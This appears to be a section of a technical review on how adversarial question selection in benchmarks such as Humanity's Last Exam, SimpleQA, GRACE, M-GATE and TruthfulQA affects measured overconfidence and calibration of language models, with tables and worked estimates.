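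### Two measures of confidence on SimpleQA

Wei and colleagues measured the confidence of o1-preview, o1-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on SimpleQA in two ways. They first asked each model for its best guess and a confidence from 0% to 100%. Accuracy rose with stated confidence but was well below it for every model.

They then asked each question 100 times, with the models set to vary their replies, and measured how often the most common answer appeared. Its accuracy rose with its frequency too, and for o1-preview the two were roughly equal. By both measures, o1-preview was better calibrated than o1-mini, and GPT-4o was better calibrated than GPT-4o-mini.

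Both curves for o1-preview come from the same questions, so the choice of questions cannot be the whole explanation. Suppose that o1-preview was right 60% of the time when it stated 90% confidence, and also right 60% of the time when it gave the same answer in 60 of 100 replies. What this implies about the pool of candidate questions depends on the retention ratio:

| Retention ratio | Accuracy of these answers in the pool | Stated confidence of 90% | Answer frequency of 60% |
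|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30 points too high | Correct |
| 0.25 | 86% | 4 points too high | 26 points too low |

No single ratio makes both measures calibrated on the pool. If the filter had little effect on o1-preview, the model's stated confidence was much too high. If the filter had a large effect, its stated confidence may have been nearly right, but its answers varied far more than its accuracy on the pool would justify.

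SimpleQA's selection rule should have affected the calibration of answer frequency most at the highest frequencies. Suppose all four of the trainer's sample answers came from one model. The trainer would keep a question that the model answers correctly 95% of the time with a probability of 19%, because all four samples would usually be right. The trainer would almost always keep a question to which the model gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time. If the model's answer frequency was calibrated in the pool, the answers it gives 95% of the time would be right about 78% of the time on the finished test, instead of 95%.

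The curve for o1-preview stayed close to the diagonal, which suggests either that its errors overlapped only partly with those of the GPT-4 filter models or that its answer frequency was too low to begin with. The frequency may have been low partly because Wei and colleagues grouped replies by matching their text. If 90 of 100 replies gave the same answer but 30 of those worded it differently, the recorded frequency would be 60%. Most answers are short names, dates and numbers, which limits this problem but does not remove it.

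The contrast shows that SimpleQA's questions do not make every measure of confidence look too high. It is also good but inconclusive evidence that o1-preview's stated confidence would have been too high on the unfiltered questions.

Wei and colleagues also wanted to know whether questions chosen to be hard for GPT-4o would be easy for other companies' models. They were not:

| Model | Correct | Declined to answer | Incorrect |
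|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 1.0% | 60.8% |
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 9.2% | 48.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5% | 39.6% | 36.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 35.0% | 36.1% |

The calibration curves cover only OpenAI's models, but for other models, declining to answer is a rough sign of low confidence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined about a third of the questions and answered 44.5% of the rest correctly. It gave far fewer wrong answers than GPT-4o, partly because the questions were selected using GPT-4 models' failures and partly because it declined more often.

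### GRACE

None of these results show how people would have done on the same questions. *GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) tested both people and models on questions in the style of quizbowl, an American team quiz. Each question gives at least five sentences of clues to one answer, ordered from hardest to easiest. In a match, a team can interrupt at any point by pressing a buzzer. A correct answer earns 10 points and an early wrong one loses 5, so players should buzz only when they are confident enough.

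Sung and colleagues had experienced writers compose 243 questions while a screen showed them GPT-3.5's guess and confidence after every sentence. The writers were told to keep the guess wrong until at least the second-to-last sentence and to make sure that most people could answer by the end. The researchers also wanted the model's confidence in right answers to stay low until the last two sentences, and they encouraged clues that produced confident wrong guesses.

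Sung and colleagues held 93 matches with 17 human teams and three models: GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Mistral-7b-Instruct. GPT-4 and GPT-4o buzzed with wrong answers substantially more often than people. In a separate survey, 15 players gave a guess after every clue and said whether they would buzz. For most of each question, GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more accurate than the bottom three quarters of these players. But when their guess was right, people were usually more than 50% likely to buzz, while the models stayed below 45%. They concluded that models are overconfident when wrong and underconfident when right.

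People could answer the questions, so the models' failures did not come mainly from wrong answer keys or questions too ambiguous to answer. The human comparison also shows that people and models can differ in how well they decide when to answer, even when the models know more.

The GRACE result is weaker evidence that people are better calibrated in general, because theq​uestion writers selected clues that misled a model but didn't also select clues that misled people. Even if people and models were equally well calibrated on ordinary quiz questions, the models would look worse on GRACE, since the retention ratio would be well below 1 for them and close to 1 for people. A fairer comparison would include an equal number of questions chosen because people got them wrong.

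The results also closely match the instructions given to the question writers. Clues that make GPT-3.5 confident when wrong and hesitant when right will tend to have the same effect on any model with similar knowledge and tendencies. Sung and colleagues also set the confidence threshold for buzzing using ordinary quiz questions. A threshold that works well on those questions will make a model buzz too readily on questions chosen to be hard for models, even if its confidence was accurate on ordinary ones.

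They also asked six models to state their confidence as a number. The expected calibration error was 22 points for GPT-4o, 26 for GPT-4, 39 for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and 78 for Mistral-7b-Instruct. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 9% after a fifth of the clues to 54% after all of them, and averaged about 32%. Its mean stated confidence was therefore at most about 54% (32 plus the 22-point error), much lower than on Humanity's Last Exam. The two tests used different prompts and questions, but GPT-4o evidently can state low confidence when it has only a few vague clues.

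Their own measure, CalScore, is less suited to separating calibration from accuracy. It multiplies the model's confidence by +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, then averages the results and rescales them so that 0 is best and 1 is worst. With a linear rescaling, a judge who says "30%" every time and is right 30% of the time would score 0.56 despite perfect calibration. GPT-4 scored 0.58 at this stage. CalScore then gives more weight to clues that few people have answered correctly, which penalizes confident errors that users would be unlikely to catch. This makes it a reasonable measure of how much a model would help or mislead people.

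### What the builders and commentators concluded

On their leaderboard page, Phan and colleagues call the first results, with calibration errors above 80 points and accuracy below 10%, "strong evidence for confabulation/hallucination in all measured models". In the main text of the journal article, they drop this wording and say that the models often gave wrong answers with high confidence and failed to recognize when questions exceeded their capabilities.

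The first half of that description is well supported, because the models did state high confidence in wrong answers, and someone who relied on those answers would have been misled. The second half is less certain because it assumes that a well-calibrated model could have recognized that the questions were difficult. This is plausible for a question about hummingbird tendons but less plausible for a misleading question.

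The journal article acknowledges that the filter is partly responsible for the low accuracy, but it does not include the same caveat for the calibration results, which need it equally.

Commentators have sometimes left out this caution even when discussing accuracy. Riemer and Peter (2026) wrote about the journal article the week it was published, under the headline *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'*. The headline makes a low score sound like a failed examination, but the test's creators removed questions that models could answer, which doesn't happen in an ordinary examination.

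The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* includes miscalibration on Humanity's Last Exam in a general Risk Index. The index averages six tests of hazardous behavior on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. The 35-point difference in calibration error between the least and most accurate groups on the leaderboard would change the index by about 6 points if it enters the average unchanged. A developer could therefore improve a model's safety score by making the model more knowledgeable, even if its stated confidence stayed the same.

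The index can still reveal real differences between models of similar accuracy, such as the two that got 46% right with calibration errors of 20 and 51. But those differences were measured on 2,500 questions that earlier models had failed. To conclude that a model is also overconfident on the questions people normally ask, researchers would need to know how strongly the filter selected for questions that model gets wrong, or test the same model on unfiltered questions, as Scale AI did when it gave o3 and o4-mini simple math problems.

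## The same models on selected and unselected questions

OpenAI's o3 model, released in 2025, had a far lower calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam than earlier models. In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI’s o3 and o4-mini?*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) examined whether o3 was better at judging whether its answers were correct or was just less confident about everything. They gave o3 and three other OpenAI models the same prompt on that exam and on GSM8K, a set of simple math problems that all four nearly always solve.

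| Model | Last Exam: correct | Confidence | Overconfidence score | GSM8K: correct | Confidence | Overconfidence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 20.3% | 55% | +35 | 96.7% | 84% | −13 |
| o4-mini | 18.1% | 77% | +59 | 96.9% | 99% | +2 |
| o3-mini (text-only questions on the exam) | 13.4% | 96% | +83 | 96.2% | 100% | +4 |
| o1 | 8.0% | 93% | +85 | 96.4% | 100% | +4 |

The confidence of o1 and o3-mini rose by only 7 and 4 points between the two tests, while their accuracy rose by more than 80 points. Their good scores on GSM8K are weak evidence that they are well calibrated, because a model that is certain of everything will look well calibrated on any test where it gets nearly everything right.

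On GSM8K, o3 was underconfident by 13 points. Its accuracy rose by 76 points between the tests while its confidence rose by 29, or about 0.4 points for each point of accuracy. The confidence of Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's quiz-takers rose with accuracy at about the same rate.

On the exam, o3's stated confidence was spread almost evenly between 0% and 100%. Han and colleagues replaced its confidence figures with random numbers and got a calibration error of 36, barely worse than o3's 34. The model's accuracy also had no clear relation to its confidence, so its lower calibration error came from stating lower confidence, not from distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

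On GSM8K, o3's underconfidence also depended on the prompt. When Han and colleagues asked the models to explain their confidence as well as state it, o3's mean confidence rose from 84% to 90% and its calibration error fell from 24 to 9, although it never gave the explanations.

Han and colleagues report calibration errors for the exam that are about 1 to 3 points smaller than the overconfidence scores in the table (83 against 85 for o1). Calibration error can't be smaller than overconfidence when both come from the same answers, so the calibration calculation probably left some answers out. Limits on mean confidence derived from this exam's calibration errors may therefore be a few points too low.

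The comparison shows that these models' overconfidence depends heavily on the test, but it doesn't show why. GSM8K is a separate test, not a sample of the questions that contributors tried out for Humanity's Last Exam, and it differs from the exam in subject and difficulty as well as in how its builders chose the questions.

Difficulty can raise overconfidence even when questions were not selected based on errors. The tests Michael and colleagues used included LifeEval, which has four levels of difficulty, set by how close an answer must be to count as right. Models became more overconfident as the accepted margin shrank. On two easy sets, SciQ and SAT-EN, the models were consistently underconfident.

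Hard tests can also weaken the link between confidence and accuracy. This link is often measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means confidence is no help in telling right answers from wrong ones. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) reports that one model had an AUROC of 0.78 on the medical test MedQA, where its accuracy was 72%, and 0.89 on another medical test, where its accuracy was 81%. On the much harder MedXpertQA, where its accuracy was 15%, the model was no more confident when right than when wrong. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, got 41% right on MedXpertQA but had an AUROC of 0.41, so it tended to be more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

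Favoring questions that models answer wrongly, regardless of their confidence, would not lower AUROC. For example, keeping every wrong answer and a random quarter of the right ones does not change the distribution of confidence within either group, so AUROC stays the same. The drop on MedXpertQA must have another cause. Its questions may mislead models as Koriat's geography questions misled students, or they may cover topics on which the models cannot judge their own knowledge.

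### Grammar questions that fooled a panel of models

A closer comparison uses questions that the same people wrote for the same purpose. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested whether models can tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in 30 languages. Three professional linguists per language wrote the sentences. As they worked, an app showed them which of five models misjudged each sentence. The models were Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.1.

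A sentence qualified if at least two of the five models misjudged it, and the linguists were paid only for qualifying sentences. Three models misjudged a Finnish sentence about going to Thailand that had the wrong case ending on "Thailand". Two other linguists then checked each sentence without seeing which models had misjudged it, and about 17% of the sentences failed. For each language, Burkert and colleagues kept roughly the hardest 50 sentences with an error and the hardest 50 without one.

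They kept 9% of the validated sentences that had fooled no panel model, 33% of those that had fooled one, 62% for two, 81% for three and 95% for four or five. They evidently included some sentences that didn't meet the two-model rule.

The score is the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \times TN - FP \times FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

$TP$ is the number of faulty sentences that the model flags and $FN$ the number it misses. $TN$ is the number of correct sentences it accepts and $FP$ the number it wrongly flags. MCC is +1 if every judgement is right, about 0 for random guessing and −1 if every judgement is wrong. If half of the sentences are faulty and the model makes both kinds of mistake equally often, MCC is twice the accuracy minus 1, so an MCC of 0.36 corresponds to 68% correct.

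Burkert and colleagues also tested five models on 541 validated sentences that they had left out of the test. The percentages below are approximate conversions from MCC.

| Model | Selected sentences | Left-out sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.36 (68%) | 0.94 (97%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.36 (68%) | 0.89 (95%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.30 (65%) | 0.91 (96%) |
| GPT-5.5 High | 0.18 (59%) | 0.90 (95%) |
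| GPT-5.4 | −0.16 (42%) | 0.68 (84%) |

None of these five models was on the panel, but all of them did far worse on the selected sentences than on the unselected ones, and GPT-5.4 scored below chance on the selected sentences. Errors in the answer key are unlikely to explain much of this drop, because both sets had passed the same check by linguists.

However, the differences in the table are larger than the effect of selection, because the left-out sentences were themselves selected for being easy. Burkert and colleagues describe these sentences as having "no adversarial selection at all", but they used only those that had fooled at most one panel model. A random sample of the candidates would have given lower scores.

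The published counts limit how much the final selection could have lowered accuracy. Before that selection, each language had roughly 110 to 140 valid candidates, of which 100 went into the test. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 68 of the 100 right. If there were 140 candidates and it would have got the other 40 right, its accuracy on all 140 would be 77%. The final selection can account for at most 9 points of the 29-point difference between the two columns. The linguists did most of the selecting earlier, when they discarded or reworked sentences that the panel judged correctly, and the counts don't include those sentences.

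Within the test, other models also tended to score lower on sentences that more of the panel had got wrong. The median model scored 0.19 on selected sentences that two panel models had got wrong, 0 on those that three had got wrong and −0.35 on those that four or five had got wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.51, 0.44 and −0.03. The last group contained a larger share of faulty sentences, so these figures indicate the trend more reliably than the exact differences.

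Selecting the questions this way lowered scores somewhat more for models from the same companies as the panel models. For each panel company, Burkert and colleagues rescored all models on the sentences that had fooled at least two of the other four panel members. Relative to other models, Meta's gained 0.11, DeepSeek's and xAI's each gained 0.07, and Google's gained 0.02, while OpenAI's lost 0.01. But the lowest score on the whole test, −0.34, was Qwen 3-235B's, and its maker had no model on the panel.

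The study prompted the models to answer only "Yes" or "No", so it measured their accuracy but not their confidence. If the models were equally confident on both sets, their overconfidence scores would differ by 27 to 42 points. If they were less confident on the selected sentences, which were harder, the difference would be smaller.

### Effects on the filter model and on other models

The performance of the older models that Phang and colleagues tested also fell most when the filter was a closely related model. Their automatic method trains many simple classifiers on the filter model's internal representations of the examples. It deletes the examples that most of these classifiers get right, then repeats this on the rest. In most cases, the first round removed more than half of the examples.

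Phang and colleagues also ranked the models by accuracy before and after filtering. When they filtered the questions with the same base model as the one being ranked, almost every model dropped several places and none rose. The strongest filters left the models' scores on the inference tests within about 10 points of one another, so small differences in accuracy could move a model several places. But if those small differences alone explained the drops, some models would have risen.

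They found the same pattern in ANLI, a test made up of examples that people wrote to fool a particular model. In the second and third rounds, that model was RoBERTa-Large, which scored well below chance. Most other models scored at about chance, and only the largest DeBERTa models did better. Stronger filters also left examples on which human annotators agreed less, so part of the lost accuracy may reflect doubtful answer keys.

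TruthfulQA allows a similar comparison between its filtered and unfiltered questions. Lin and colleagues published average truth scores for the whole test and for the unfiltered questions, which together determine the scores on the filtered questions. The last column gives the retention ratio that would produce the difference in scores if both sets came from the same pool.

| Model | Filtered questions | Unfiltered questions | Implied retention ratio |
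|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B, the filter model, with the filtering prompt | 14% | 28% | 0.42 |
| GPT-3 175B, with a prompt encouraging truthful answers | 58% | 60% | 0.93 |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 22% | 26% | 0.80 |
| GPT-Neo/J 6B | 24% | 29% | 0.78 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 29% | 30% | 0.96 |
| UnifiedQA 2.8B | 40% | 38% | 1.09 |

The filter halved the score of the model used to select the questions but hardly affected most of the others. Even that model lost only about 2 points with a different prompt. The different prompt made it more likely to give a noncommittal answer, which Lin and colleagues count as true, so the two rows for GPT-3 175B are not directly comparable. Still, they suggest that many of the errors that decided the selection were specific to one model with one prompt.

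Filtering could make a calibrated judge appear overconfident by at most 21 points at a retention ratio of 0.42, and by at most 6 points at 0.78. These limits don't include the effect of how the questions were written. Lin and colleagues wrote the unfiltered questions after learning what fooled GPT-3, so both sets contain far more misleading questions than a random sample would.

TruthfulQA changed one to three words in its questions to turn them into ordinary trivia or common-sense questions. Larger models were more truthful than smaller ones on the edited questions but generally less truthful on the originals. The form of the questions was almost the same, so the popular misconceptions behind the original questions must have caused much of the difference.

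*Benchmark Inflation* (2024) found that two later GPT-3 models, Babbage-002 and Davinci-002, also did significantly better on the unfiltered questions. The GPT-3 version that Lin and colleagues used as a filter is no longer available, so nobody can apply the same filter to new questions.

Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, filtered 11,990 multiple-choice questions from a Ukrainian exam for judges and kept the rejected ones too. Ovcharov showed Claude Haiku 4.5 each question's four answers without the question, in eight random orders, and rejected the question if the model picked the right answer at least five times. This left 8,128 questions that the model supposedly could not guess.

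With the question hidden, Haiku's accuracy was 38.3% on the whole set and 20.4% on the items that remained after filtering, which gives a retention ratio of 0.41. GPT-5.6, which played no part in the filtering, got 51.5% of the remaining items right. On a sample of rejected items, eleven of twelve models scored between 51.8% and 78.9%. If GPT-5.6 scored 78.9%, its accuracy on the whole set would be about 60% and its retention ratio 0.70. At these ratios, the filter could make a calibrated Haiku look overconfident by up to 22 percentage points and a calibrated GPT-5.6 by up to about 9.

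This agrees with the prediction that a weak filter has less effect on a stronger model. *DRBENCHER* (2026) reports that 78.8% of the research questions that passed a difficulty filter based on gpt-oss-120b also passed one based on Llama 4 Maverick. This overlap isn't evidence against the prediction, because it doesn't show how a filter affects a stronger successor. Llama 4 Maverick was the weaker model and should fail on most questions that a stronger one fails.

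### Studies that also measured confidence

No published study appears to have measured stated confidence on both the filtered questions and a random sample of the pool they came from, though two studies come close.

*When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025) used both the filtered and unfiltered questions in TruthfulQA. One model gave the true answer, another argued for a false one, and a third judged between them. The score combined how often the judge chose the false answer with how confident it was. Most of the five models tested did worse on the unfiltered questions, although Mistral 7B and Qwen 14B did slightly worse on the filtered ones. We would expect this if a filter based on GPT-3 has little effect on later models. But the score depends on how persuasive the false argument was, and it does not compare confidence with accuracy.

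*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) tested 22 models on two versions of the same questions, with the same right answers but different wrong options. The wrong options were more widely known than the right answer in the first version and less widely known in the second. About 29% of the models' errors on the first version were on questions that the same model answered correctly on the second. The popular wrong options, not a complete lack of knowledge, caused these errors.

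When models chose a very popular option in the first version, their mean confidence was 51.6% and their accuracy was 2.7%, a gap of 49 points. The right answer in that version was always less popular than the wrong ones, so selecting the very popular choices selects almost only errors. Even a calibrated model would look badly overconfident on those choices.

### Estimating the share due to selection

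Suppose a researcher gives a model the selected questions and a random sample of the pool they came from, using the same prompt. Let $G_{\text{sel}}$ and $G_{\text{pool}}$ be its overconfidence scores on the two sets. Then

$$\text{share due to selection} = \frac{G_{\text{sel}} - G_{\text{pool}}}{G_{\text{sel}}}$$

If the score is 40 points on the selected questions and 10 on the random sample, selection accounts for 30 of the 40 points, or 75%. The share is 100% if the model is calibrated on the pool and more than 100% if it is underconfident there.

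In Dorst's study of US cities, people were overconfident by about 12 points on all the pairs and 30 on the hard ones, which gives a share of 60%. The true share is probably a little lower, because he sorted the pairs using the same answers that he then scored. With only about 21 answers per pair, some pairs will have counted as hard by chance.

The numerator can also be written with accuracy $A$ and mean confidence $C$:

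$$G_{\text{sel}} - G_{\text{pool}} = (A_{\text{pool}} - A_{\text{sel}}) - (C_{\text{pool}} - C_{\text{sel}})$$

M-GATE and the other accuracy studies measure only the drop in accuracy. If models are also less confident on the selected questions, that drop overstates the effect of selection on overconfidence.

The choice of comparison set matters even more. Suppose Gemini 3.1 Pro had stated 90% confidence on every grammar sentence. Its overconfidence score would be 22 points on the selected sentences and −7 on the left-out ones. Comparing these two scores, selection would seem to explain 132% of the overconfidence. If the comparison set were instead the largest pool of valid candidates consistent with the published counts, the model's score on that pool would be at least 13 points, and the final selection would explain at most 41% of the overconfidence.

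For Humanity's Last Exam, we can set an upper limit on how much of o1's overconfidence selection explains. As one of the filter models, o1 can have been right on at most about 81% of the contributors' attempts. Han and colleagues measured its mean confidence on the finished exam at 93%. If it was at least that confident on the attempts, as we would expect, it was overconfident on them by at least 12 points. Selection can then explain at most 73 of its 85 points of overconfidence on the finished exam, or 86%.

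There is no useful lower limit, because nobody has published o1's accuracy on the attempts. At a constant 93% confidence, the share would vary as follows:

| Assumed accuracy of o1 on all attempts | Overconfidence score on the attempts | Share due to selection |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | +73 | 14% |
| 50% | +43 | 49% |
| 70% | +23 | 73% |
| 81% | +12 | 86% |

Contributors were trying to write questions the models would get wrong, so the attempts were not a random sample of academic questions either. A share of 86% on this pool would not show how overconfident o1 is on questions written without that aim.

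For o3, the shape of the calibration curve is more informative than the average. Its confidence was spread almost evenly over the scale. If it had been calibrated on the pool, a retention ratio of about 0.13 would bring its accuracy down to 20%. But its accuracy should then have risen from about 1% on answers given with 10% confidence to about 50% on those given with 90% confidence. Han and colleagues found no such rise. Either o3's confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy before selection, or the selection strongly favored its confident errors. The first explanation is more likely, because o3 was not a filter model.

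Even with perfect data, if a test maker prefers visibly hard questions and the model does not lower its confidence on them, the formula will count the model's own error as an effect of selection. To separate the two, researchers could ask people or other models to rate how hard each question looks, then compare selected and random questions with the same rating.

A proper estimate for a language model would need several things that no published study combines:

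- the rejected questions, including those that writers discarded after seeing the models' answers
- stated confidence on both sets, obtained with the same prompt
- an equally careful check of the answer keys in both sets
- new answers to the selected questions, separate from those that decided the selection
- results for the filter model and for at least one model that had no part in the filtering

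The sample does not need to be large, because with 500 questions in each set and scores of 40 and 10 points, the standard error of the share would be about 5 percentage points. Ovcharov's exam questions meet the first condition almost completely, and researchers could ask any current model for its confidence on them. But that filter removed questions that a model could guess without reading them, which differs from keeping the questions that a model gets wrong.

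## Controlled experiments on the confidence of language models

Rejected questions are often lost, so some researchers start with questions chosen without regard to whether models get them wrong. Michael and colleagues tested 11 language models on six sets of such questions and registered their analysis plan before collecting data. They classed five as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before replying, and the other six as chat models.

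The models were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time, so they were overconfident by 9 percentage points. The table shows the published results for each set, averaged over the 11 models.

| Set | Task | Items | Correct | Mean confidence | Overconfidence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 2,503 | 82% | 92% | +10 |
| SciQ | Science questions with four options | 995 | 96% | 91% | −5 |
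| SAT-EN | Reading questions from a college entrance test | 173 | 94% | 82% | −12 |
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from a law school entrance test | 86 | 59% | 84% | +25 |
| HaluEval | Judging a supplied answer | 1,790 | 52% | 69% | +17 |
| LifeEval | Predicting age at death | 751 | 53% | 61% | +7 |

The 9-point average depends on the mix of question sets, and HaluEval contributes a lot to it. On HaluEval, the models rated supplied answers instead of answering the questions themselves. About half of the supplied answers were deliberately false, so the 52% "accuracy" is the share that were true. The gap is still 9 points when every item counts equally, but it falls to about 6 without HaluEval.

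BoolQ is a better test, and the models were overconfident on it even though they got 82% right. Juslin and colleagues had found no study in which people were significantly overconfident on randomly chosen questions while getting more than 75% right. But eight of the 11 models scored between 83% and 86% on BoolQ, which may mean that ambiguous questions or wrong answer keys limited their scores.

The logic puzzles produced the largest gap. Four models got 95% to 97% of them right, probably because they worked through the puzzles before writing their replies, where the prompt limited reasoning to 100 words. The other seven got 37% right on average with 78% confidence, an overconfidence score of 41 points. Nobody used a model to filter these questions, although the writers of an entrance test do look for questions that people find hard.

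Michael and colleagues kept only the questions that every model had answered in a usable format, which reduced the puzzles from 230 to 86. A calibrated model with 78% confidence would have got about 50 of the 230 wrong, but the seven models averaged 54 wrong answers on the 86 puzzles alone. Discarding questions therefore can't explain the whole gap between the models' confidence and their accuracy.

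### Random questions with numerical answers

In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) came closer to a representative set of questions in the psychologists' sense. From four databases on personality, health and jobs, they listed every valid question of certain forms, such as the rate of diabetes for each country, sex and year. They dropped groups with too few people and drew 100 questions at random from each database. Eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered with an estimate and a range meant to contain the true value 95% of the time.

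The models' 95% ranges contained the correct answer only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and how long it reasoned. The rate was 43% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 20% for GPT-5.2. For question selection to lower a calibrated model's rate from 95% to 44%, a test maker would have to be about 24 times as likely to include a question whose answer fell outside the model's range as one whose answer fell inside it. The questions were drawn at random, which rules this out.

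People do badly with ranges too, so this result is weak evidence about confidence in single answers. The 400 questions also amount to fewer than 400 independent tests, because one shared error can make many ranges wrong at once. On one health survey, for example, the models' median estimate was 18% when the true median was 40%. Some questions were vague. One asked how many Germans are "extremely high in Conscientiousness" without defining the term, though a calibrated model would have widened its range to allow for that.

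### LifeEval

Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to study difficulty by itself. Each question gives a person's sex and an age they have reached, such as a man who has lived to at least 25. The model guesses the person's age at death and states how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. A narrower range makes the question harder without otherwise changing the task.

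The researchers scored each guess with US life tables, which give the chance of dying at each age. If the model guesses age $k$ and the range is $r$ years either way, the true probability of success is

$$P = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\,q_i$$

where $S_i$ is the chance that such a person lives to age $i$ and $q_i$ is the chance that someone who reaches age $i$ dies at that age.

The models were overconfident by about 25 points on the narrowest range, where their mean confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. They were underconfident by about 12 points on the widest range, where their mean confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%.

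Nobody could have chosen LifeEval's questions for the errors they produce. The original 808 appear to cover every combination of two sexes, four ranges and 101 ages, and none concerns a particular person whose age at death might be surprising. LifeEval also prevents luck in the scores from creating a hard-easy effect, because it scores each answer by its probability of being right instead of by a single outcome, and measures difficulty by the best score that any guess could achieve. The design doesn't remove noise in the stated confidence or the limits of the scale.

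### Reasoning models and chat models

For each model, Michael and colleagues calculated how much overconfidence rises as the best achievable score falls. A slope of 0 means that confidence adjusts fully to difficulty, and a slope of 1 means that it does not adjust at all. The average slope was 0.17 for reasoning models and 0.73 for chat models. The last column below shows how often each model's replies contained strong signs that it had recalled figures from the life tables.

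| Model | Type | Mean confidence | True probability | Slope | Recalled the tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 57% | 54% | 0.05 | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 53% | 54% | 0.09 | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Reasoning | 53% | 54% | 0.18 | 0% |
| o3 | Reasoning | 54% | 54% | 0.19 | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 50% | 54% | 0.33 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chat | 64% | 54% | 0.19 | 35% |
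| GPT-4o | Chat | 60% | 55% | 0.60 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 64% | 53% | 0.78 | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Chat | 72% | 54% | 0.87 | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chat | 60% | 48% | 0.94 | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Chat | 80% | 53% | 1.00 | 0% |

Recalling the tables would make the task much easier and may explain the very low slopes of DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It does not explain the low slope of Claude Sonnet 3.7, which was still 0.18 on the 692 questions where its replies showed no sign of recall. Claude Haiku 3's slope was 0.99 on a similar subset.

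The two types overlap more than their averages suggest. Gemini 2.5 Flash counted as a chat model, but it solved the logic puzzles as well as the best reasoning models did and had a similar slope on LifeEval. Without it, the chat models' average slope would be 0.84. The reasoning models were also generally newer and more capable, so the comparison doesn't show that reasoning itself made confidence follow difficulty.

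Good calibration on LifeEval did not carry over to every task. Gemini 2.5 Pro's mean confidence on LifeEval was within one percentage point of the true probability, but on BoolQ it was 99% confident and 85% accurate. On HaluEval, Claude Sonnet 4's average confidence in the supplied answers was 96%, but only 52% of them were true.

### Whether regression explains the slope

Michael and colleagues attribute the hard-easy effect to regression to the mean, which occurs because confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy. LifeEval is unusually well suited to testing this explanation, and the results mostly count against it.

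With luck removed from the scores, random noise in confidence can create a slope only where the ends of the scale cut the noise off. To estimate this effect, suppose a model starts with calibrated confidence, adds bell-shaped noise and sets any figure outside the scale to 0% or 100%. Noise with a standard deviation of 38 points would lower confidence from 92% to the observed 80.5% on the widest range. But the same noise would raise it from 9.6% to only about 20% on the narrowest range, where the observed figure was 34%. Reaching 34% would take a standard deviation of more than 90 points, which is close to picking numbers at random. The researchers also set every model except o3 to give its most likely reply, so those models' replies varied little between attempts.

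The correlation between stated confidence and true probability supports the same conclusion. It averaged 0.94 for reasoning models and 0.48 for chat models, so the chat models' confidence was a poorer signal. But their slope of 0.73 means that confidence rose by only about 0.27 points for each point of true probability. Together, these figures imply that the chat models' confidence varied only a little more than half as much as the true probabilities did, whereas added noise would have increased its variation.

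The chat models' confidence was therefore compressed as well as noisy. Claude Haiku 3 was the extreme case, with an average confidence of 80% that hardly changed with difficulty. This looks more like Moore and Healy's account, in which a judge starts from a usual level of confidence and adjusts only partway toward what the evidence supports. A small adjustment can be sensible when the evidence is unreliable, but here the question stated the width of the range, and a rough idea of how ages at death vary is enough to tell that a guess will seldom be right to within a year.

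### Comparison with people

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, asked whether question difficulty affects models' confidence as it does people's. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B multiple-choice science questions at high school, college and expert level. They concluded that the models, like people, were underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones, but that the models' confidence varied less with difficulty than people's did.

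GPT-4o got 72% right in high school physics and 35% in expert chemistry. If nearly all of its published calibration error was overconfidence, its mean confidence fell only from about 93% to 84%, or 0.25 points for each point that its accuracy fell. Among the students in Moore and Healy's experiment, whose data Xu and colleagues used for comparison, mean confidence fell 0.88 points for each point of accuracy lost.

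The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the students estimated their total scores after each quiz, while GPT-4o rated single answers. When Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o answer ten questions and then estimate how many it got right, its figure rose to about 0.5. The students also got fewer than one in ten answers right on the hard quizzes, and someone who can't think of an answer to most of the questions can easily tell that they did badly. The figure was only about 0.4 for Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's quiz-takers, who rated single answers to two-choice questions.

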